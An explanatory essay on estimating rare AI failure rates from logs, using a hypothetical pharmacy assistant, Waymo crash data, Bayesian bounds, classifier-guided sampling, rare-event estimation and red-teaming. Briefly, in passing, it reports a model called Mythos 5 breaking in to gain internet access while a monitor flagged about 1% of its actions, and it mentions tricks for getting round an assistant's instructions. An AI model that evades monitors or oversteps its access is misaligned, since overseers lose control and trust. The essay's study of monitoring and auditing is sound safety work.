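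Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The evidence on crashes and injuries is now strong. An insurers' research institute studied about 50 million of those miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Because the difference was so large, it took fewer miles to establish than a 20% improvement would have. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer serious or fatal crashes than human drivers would have had. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58.

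Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to report on deaths separately, as Clubic notes. With no deaths over 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 1.09. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data* (2026) on the Arizona news site tucson.com. Waymo may bear no blame, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the upper bound rises to 1.75, and Waymo would need about 435 million miles to bring it below the human rate.

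So Kalra and Paddock were right about deaths but, in a sense, too pessimistic about everything else. Waymo got its miles by carrying passengers on public roads, so the public bore the risk while the company gathered evidence. An AI developer that relies on a long clean record exposes its users to risk in the same way. If the failure could kill many people at once, waiting for such a record is a poor way to find out whether the system is safe.

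### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three doesn't account for what the team knew about the assistant before reading the sample, which is usually a good deal. Engineers may have tested the dose filter, for example, or run an earlier version for a year. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the breach rate before the sample is read. Updating the prior with the sample gives a posterior, the probability distribution for the breach rate afterwards.

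One convenient family of priors is equivalent to having already seen m clean conversations. After n more clean conversations, the 95% upper limit is about 3/(m + n). Suppose an outside auditor starts out knowing almost nothing and uses m = 1, while the pharmacy's engineers think their earlier evidence is equivalent to 300,000 clean conversations.

| 95% upper limit | Auditor | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
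| Before the sample | 95 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After 3,000 clean conversations | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 101,000 |
| After 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10.1 million |

After 3,000 conversations, the engineers' limit is about 100 times as strict as the auditor's, but almost all of that difference comes from the prior rather than the sample. The two limits agree only after 30 million conversations, when neither depends on the prior.

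Littlewood and Strigini make the same objection with a stricter requirement. They suppose that a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and that it has run for 1,000 hours in testing without failing. In their example, an engineer who concludes that the system meets the requirement must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. Someone who starts from ignorance can conclude only that the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours.

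A strong prior therefore needs evidence of its own, and a good track record provides less than it seems to. If we start out knowing nothing about a team's methods, and its five earlier assistants all met the standard, the chance that the sixth will meet it is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. Even that figure holds only if the sixth resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

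Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use earlier evidence without assuming more than that evidence supports. The assessor can supply a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below one in a million" instead of a full distribution. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion once the sample is taken into account.

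Suppose the pharmacy wants to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. In the worst case, the 90% sits at exactly one in a million and the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where a clean sample is hardest to distinguish from a good system. The confidence after n clean conversations is then:

0.9 × (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

After 3,000 clean conversations, this is 92%. Because of the earlier evidence, it reaches 95% after about 7,500, a quarter of the 30,000 that the rule of three requires.

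The saving disappears if the pharmacy wants to show that the rate is below one in a million, the same level as in its prior statement. The worst-case prior then puts 90% of the probability at one in a million and 10% just above it. A clean sample is almost equally likely at either rate, so the confidence stays at 90% however many logs the team reads. To raise it, the assessor would have to justify a more detailed prior.

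Researchers at City, University of London, have reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem by asking what driving adds to the claims that were justified beforehand. One of them defends this approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, arguing that nobody would develop a car without first taking abundant precautions. The same researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

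A prior is most useful when the claimed failure rate is moderate, because it can save a lot of reading and the sample can still show that it's wrong. If the engineers claim a failure rate of one in 10 million, a sample of 3,000 logs would almost certainly be clean even if the true rate were 100 times higher.

### What a larger sample doesn't cure

Reading more conversations reliably helps with only one obstacle, the rarity of the failure. If the team reads ten times as many and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is ten times lower. Three other obstacles can remain even after the team has read everything.

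A single fault can produce many breaches at once. Suppose two assistants both average one stated dose a month. The first states doses at random, in one conversation out of 10 million. The second states them only after a faulty update, which has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each month and causes 10,000 of them. A team could read every conversation with the second assistant for a year and would almost certainly find nothing. Each update counts as one trial, so 12 monthly updates without trouble leave a 95% upper bound of 22% on the chance that the next one is faulty. This is a more extreme form of the clustering that reduces a sample's effective size. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

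The monitor may also be unable to recognise the failure. When Anthropic's offline monitor could see Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in its worst known break-in. If a monitor catches 1% of a kind of failure, 30 million clean readings provide as much evidence about that failure as 300,000 from a monitor that catches every case, and if it catches none, they provide no evidence. If the team thinks there is a 5% chance that its monitor can't detect the failure, it can't justify more than 95% confidence from clean readings alone, however many there are.

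Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought this kind of doubt had become more important. Fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the limit on confidence was now more likely to be whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that judged the results. Similarly, language models can now read millions of logs for a compliance check, so the limit on confidence is more likely to be whether reviewers can trust the models' judgments.

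Finally, the failure may need conditions that haven't occurred yet, such as a newly approved drug or a newly published trick for getting round the instructions. Once customers share such a trick, a breach that one user in 10 million discovers by accident in September could be common in October. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, although tucson.com reported that federal data showed no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. Waymo was right not to treat the clean record as a reason to carry on.

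| Obstacle | Does reading more of the same logs help? | What helps more |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is rare | Yes, in proportion | Evidence from other tests |
| One fault causes many failures | Hardly | Observing more updates, and releasing each one gradually |
| The monitor can't recognise the failure | No | Testing the monitor on known examples |
| The conditions haven't occurred | No | Creating the conditions in a test |

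### How low must the bound be?

A service with hundreds of millions of conversations can support an upper bound of one in a million on its failure rate if its monitor is good enough, and many failures that people would call rare are more common than that. Butler and Finelli's conclusion that statistics can't establish the reliability of life-critical software is therefore too strong as a general rule for AI logs.

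Littlewood and Strigini reject any fixed cut-off. They say in the 2011 article that they never set a limit, though other writers often credit their 1993 paper with one of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They pair each claim with a level of confidence and ask whether it is feasible to gather the evidence for that pair. On this view, a clean sample can always support a finding about a rare failure, as long as the finding states its bound on the failure rate.

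This is correct, but a company could state whatever bound it had the budget for. "Fewer than one in 1,000, with 95% confidence" sounds rigorous even when one failure in 1,000 would be a disaster. The severity of the harm should determine the bound, and the bound should determine the sample. For the pharmacy the calculation is:

Expected injuries a year = conversations a year × breach rate × chance that a breach causes an injury

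The pharmacy has 120 million conversations a year. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one expected serious injury a year from each kind of breach. The chances of injury below are invented.

| Kind of breach | Chance of serious injury | Highest tolerable rate | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a correct dose from a leaflet | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 120 | 360 |
| States a wrong dose of a common painkiller | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 360,000 |
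| States a wrong opioid dose for a child | 1 in 2 | 1 in 60 million | 180 million |

The team's 3,000 conversations are more than enough for the leaflets but far too few for the painkillers. For the opioids, the team would have to read 18 months of traffic without finding a breach. Targeted methods can reduce the larger sample sizes if the team knows roughly where to look.

Aviation arrived at one in a billion this way, starting from the number of accidents a whole fleet might have. The method's weakness is that it relies on an estimate of the chance of injury, and an error in that estimate changes the required sample by the same factor. It also treats one event that injures 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 separate injuries, though a regulator may reasonably want a stricter limit for the single event.

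An upper bound can be the wrong number to use in such a calculation. Suppose the pharmacy's human agents state a dose in 0.05% of conversations, and the company is deciding whether to replace them with the assistant. The assistant's upper bound after 3,000 clean conversations is 0.1%, so a cautious manager keeps the human agents. But given the auditor's prior and the clean sample, the assistant's average rate is only about 0.03%, so keeping the human agents probably leads to more stated doses. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds in later calculations can backfire in this way, and advises using the full posterior. It also warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. Another common one would give an average of about 0.017% here, half as much. The average is a sensible basis for choosing between two options, but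 a company that has to prove it meets a safety limit should still use the bound.

If the required bound is out of reach for one component, the company can rely on several to meet it together. Under British nuclear guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini described it in 1993, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a lower failure rate, separate safety mechanisms had to provide the remaining reduction.

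The pharmacy could try this for opioids. It reads 30,000 of the assistant's unfiltered draft replies and finds no breach, which puts the assistant's own rate below one in 10,000. It then feeds the filter 18,000 messages that contain such doses, and the filter blocks every one, so it misses fewer than one in 6,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in 60 million, with 48,000 readings instead of 180 million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that multiplying upper bounds compounds their pessimism, so the result errs on the side of caution.

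As with an auditor's combined checks, the multiplication is valid only if the assistant and the filter fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at failure rates this low, and Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to doubt independence. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make a second fail, even if separate teams wrote them. The 48,000 readings are good evidence that the pharmacy has two useful safeguards, but much weaker evidence for the figure of one in 60 million.

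If the company still can't support the bound, it can keep the assistant away from such questions, or somebody can decide to accept an unmeasured risk. Littlewood and Strigini thought that a decision to relax a safety requirement, at least early in a system's life, should be made openly as a social and political choice about acceptable risk. That is better than an auditor making it implicitly by signing off on 3,000 clean conversations.

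## Which methods can measure failures too rare for a random sample?

The team usually knows something about which conversations are likely to state a dose. The rule of three doesn't use that knowledge, but several other methods do, and they can measure failures that a random sample small enough to read would miss. Each method lets the team read fewer conversations by relying on an assumption.

### Reading the suspicious records first

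In two-stage review, a monitor scores every record, and people then read most of the high-scoring records and a random sample of the rest. In the earlier example, the assistant stated a dose in 1,000 of 10 million conversations, and the monitor flagged 10,899 conversations, including 900 of those 1,000. The team draws 10,000 conversations at random from the flagged conversations and another 10,000 from the rest.

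| Score band | Conversations | Read | Each one read counts as | Doses in the band | Doses the team can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,899 | 10,000 | 1.09 | 900 | 826 |
| Low | 9,989,101 | 10,000 | 999 | 100 | 0.1 |

With these Horvitz–Thompson weights, the estimate is right on average, but it won't be close to 1,000 in any single month. In about nine months in ten, the team finds no dose among the low scores and estimates 900. In about one month in ten, it finds one and estimates 1,899, because that single conversation adds 999 to the estimate, more than the 826 in the high band combined.

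The team can't discard a single dose found among the low scores as a fluke, because its estimates would be too low on average. It should ask a second person to check the conversation, since a misreading would add 999 breaches to the total. It should also report the uncertainty. If the sample has one dose among the low scores, the 95% interval for the month runs from about 925 to 6,500. If it has none, the upper limit for the low band is still about 3,000 by the rule of three.

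Two-stage review still has a much smaller standard error, about 316 doses compared with 707 for a plain random sample of 20,000 conversations. A plain sample would need 100,000 conversations to match it.

As with any strata, a poor choice of bands makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about sorting a model's answers by its stated confidence. If the monitor had flagged conversations at random, nearly all the doses would be in the low band and the standard error would rise to about 1,000, higher than the plain sample's. *ReplayAudit* (2026) found the same effect in simulated audits of outsourced model training. Guided checking took more checks than uniform checking when the data guiding the auditor showed no sign of the faulty training steps.

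Two-stage review therefore assumes that the monitor gives most breaches a high score. Reading a sample of low-scoring logs tests this assumption only weakly. If the team finds 826 doses among the high-scoring logs and none among the low-scoring logs it reads, it can be 95% confident only that the monitor caught at least 23% of all doses. The team can test the assumption with less work by planting known breaches in the logs and seeing how the monitor scores them, as long as the planted breaches are no easier to spot than real ones.

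### Pinterest's daily sample

The image-sharing site Pinterest uses a finer version of this method, with a separate weight for each item instead of two bands. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates each day what share of views went to content that broke a policy. The weight of an item is:

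w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the item's number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. An item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. The chance of selection is proportional to w. Of two items with equal views, one with a score of 0.5 is about 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.005, but counts for a hundredth as much. A language model, not the risk score, determines whether an item breaks the policy, using instructions that experts have reviewed.

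Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, the samples contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating items as random samples of views. Finding more violations doesn't improve precision to the same extent. Dobi and colleagues simulated a population in which 0.5% of items broke the rule. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Achieving the same precision with γ at 0 would take about 3.4 times as many labels. Raising γ to 2 helped a little more. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few violating items with low scores carried very large weights.

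When Pinterest updates the risk score, it checks that the old and new versions give estimates that agree within the margin of error. In the simulation, a badly degraded score produced almost no bias but widened the interval by 63%. Software flags days on which a few heavily weighted violations dominate the result. If such a day triggers an alert, the language model labels the sample again, and experts judge the most influential items before anyone accepts the change as real. People also label a random part of the sample to measure the language model's errors, and Pinterest corrects the published figure once false alarms make up about a tenth of it.

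This is good evidence that classifier-guided sampling works in routine use, though all of it comes from Pinterest, which keeps its actual rates secret. The violations were also fairly common, with a rate in the simulation 50 times the pharmacy's 0.01%. If a failure occurs in one conversation out of 10 million, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain no example unless the risk score were extremely good. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends combining the two designs, using bands to protect against a badly calibrated score and weights within each band to sample the most likely failures more often.

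### Extrapolating from the worst scores

If a team finds no breaches, it can still measure how close the assistant came to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that got a safe reply might still get a harmful one in 1 out of 10,000 tries.

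The forecaster measures this probability p for each query in a test set and converts it into a score, −log(−log p). She plots the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions this plot is close to a straight line at the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to queries too rare to appear in the test set.

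A simplified calculation for the pharmacy uses two points instead of ten. Suppose one message in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a dose out of the assistant, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of messages grows tenfold.

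| One message in | Chance of a dose, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

In a million messages, the team should therefore expect one that would get a dose about once in 15 tries, although every message in the test got a dose far less often.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those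 that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average factor of over 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

They extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, though they expect the line to hold for larger deployments. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't cover users who change what they ask.

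The forecast assumes that the line stays straight as far as the forecast goes and that the test set includes the kinds of query that produce the worst scores (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*). Suppose one customer message in 5,000 contains a trick that gets a dose half the time. A test of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing no such message. If the test contains none, the team would forecast a 0.2% chance of a dose for the worst message in 10,000, when the true chance is 50%.

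Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction with real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the other 2,050.

The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. A developer can do this but an auditor can't, and it changes the system under examination. An auditor could instead use a tenth of her data to forecast the worst scores in the rest, then compare the forecast with the measured scores. This would reveal whether the trend departs from a straight line within the range of her data, but not whether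 the system fails on a trick that appears in none of her messages.

### Making the model fail more often

Jones and colleagues built on slightly earlier research into a narrower problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how likely a model is to produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) on inputs from a specified distribution. Random sampling is little help with the rarest tokens because it almost always finds none, whether their probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

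One method is importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common, then weights each input by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this to a model's replies by sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more readily. The main danger, as with the pharmacy's low band, is that a few examples carry huge weights and make the estimate unstable. This happens when the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model. It pauses the model at intervals as it writes and gives more of the remaining samples to the partial replies that seem closest to the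 failure.

The 2024 work also tried a shortcut inside the model. It split each of n internal states into two parts and recombined them in all n² ways, as if the parts were independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities, while the earlier importance-sampling methods often find no example and return zero. Their own method is multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of commoner ones:

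P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

Researchers can split a probability of one in a billion into nine steps of one in ten and measure each step with a modest sample. At each step, they keep the cases nearest to failure and generate variations on them. Parulekar and Liu tested this method on models with one to four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. A cautious auditor could still prefer the older shortcut, because most of its errors were overestimates.

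All these methods require running the model, not just reading its logs. They estimate what it would do with a chosen set of inputs rather than what it did in September. They assume that those inputs resemble real use and that the altered draw includes every important way the model can fail. A researcher can check the second assumption by comparing the estimate with plain sampling for failures common enough to count directly, and by repeating the work with a different alteration. Agreement is reassuring, although both alterations could miss the same type of failure.

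### Counting near misses

A near miss is a failure that something stopped before it did harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance of a failure from the chance that a failure leads to harm. Measuring the chance of a failure requires tests with known error rates or logs of the near misses that a safeguard caught.

Suppose the pharmacy's filter blocks 400 replies a year that state an opioid dose for a child. In tests with 4,000 such replies, the filter let two through, or 0.05%. The estimated number that reach customers is:

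400 × 0.0005 = 0.2 a year

That is one reply every five years, a rate too low to measure with a random sample of delivered replies of any practical size. The estimate is very uncertain because the test produced only two misses. The 95% interval for the filter's miss rate implies between one reply every 40 years or so and nearly three every four years.

The calculation assumes that the filter misses real dangerous replies as often as test ones, and that every dangerous reply passes through the filter. If the assistant can also send a picture of a leaflet, which the filter doesn't read, the 400 near misses don't measure the danger from those pictures. The team can check the second assumption by tracing whether each breach it learns of, including less serious ones, passed through the filter. It should also be careful when interpreting trends in near misses, because a better filter raises their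 number while making customers safer.

Some researchers instead estimate the chance of an accident from warning signs. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, uses a curve on which this chance rises steeply once several different warning signs occur together. Data from past accidents determine where the curve steepens, so the method is of little use for a kind of accident that has never happened.

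Public lists of incidents can't replace a company's own records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of disclosed failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on which organisations publish, and that organisations seldom report cases where a safeguard worked. Those cases are the near misses this method needs.

### Two searches that overlap

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a lake or a forest by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ items, and m of them are the same, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is:

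N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the pharmacy's monitor finds 60 conversations that stated a dose and customers' complaints reveal 40, with 24 on both lists. The monitor found 24 of the 40 conversations in the complaints, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all conversations that stated a dose, the total is 60/0.6, or 100. The two lists contain 76 different conversations, so about 24 remain undiscovered. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 20 either way for the total. If only two conversations were on both lists, the estimate would be 1,200 and almost worthless.

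This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, so that a dose in the complaints is no easier for the monitor to find than any other. But blatant breaches are probably easier for both the monitor and customers to notice. Suppose there are another 300 doses worded so obscurely that neither notices them. The counts would still be 60, 40 and 24, and the team would still estimate 100 instead of 400. The estimate can also be too high if one search keeps the other from finding the same doses, for example if customers never see, and so never complain about, the replies that the monitor catches in time.

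The overlap between Anthropic's two searches for break-ins can mislead, because both looked for signs of internet access and so weren't independent. The wider search found all three July incidents and one more, which gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 and suggests that none remain to be found.

The team can check for dependence by adding a third search that works differently, such as pharmacists' reports, and comparing the estimates from each pair. It can also calculate separate totals for blatant and subtle breaches. Neither method can reveal breaches that every search is certain to miss.

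### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

A related method estimates the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 for animal species, following an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of conversations. If 3,000 conversations contain 12 kinds of failure, and six of them occurred only once, the chance of a new kind in the next conversation is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%.

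*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. Li, Hays and colleagues tried it on real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. When they used prediction-powered inference to combine human labels with those of a cheaper labeller, people had to label only 896 sessions, but the agents had to complete 8,943.

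The bound assumes that future tasks come from the same mix as the tests, or differ from it in a known way, and that people have some chance of checking every true failure, including those the labeller marks as passes. It also depends on how finely the developer divides failures into kinds. She can check how much this matters by repeating the calculation with a different division. Li and colleagues point out that no sample can bound the expected harm if an event too unlikely to detect could do unlimited harm.

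### Searching for a failure on purpose

In adversarial searching, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. This is often the quickest way to prove that a rare failure is possible, but it supports a breach claim and can't show how often customers will cause the failure. If a red team writes 10,000 messages and one of them gets the assistant to give an opioid dose, the rate of one in 10,000 reflects the red team's skill. Customers may never write a similar message, or thousands may copy it from a forum.

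Jones and colleagues describe how a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can also miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A search that finds no real failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. The evidence is somewhat stronger if someone secretly planted a weakness of the kind being searched for and the searchers found it.

Once the red team finds wording that works, the pharmacy can still use it to estimate a rate. It can search all of September's logs for similar messages, have people read every match, and count the doses. This count is a minimum for the month. To account for versions of the trick that the search missed, the team can treat the matches as the high band of a two-stage review and read a random sample of the other conversations.
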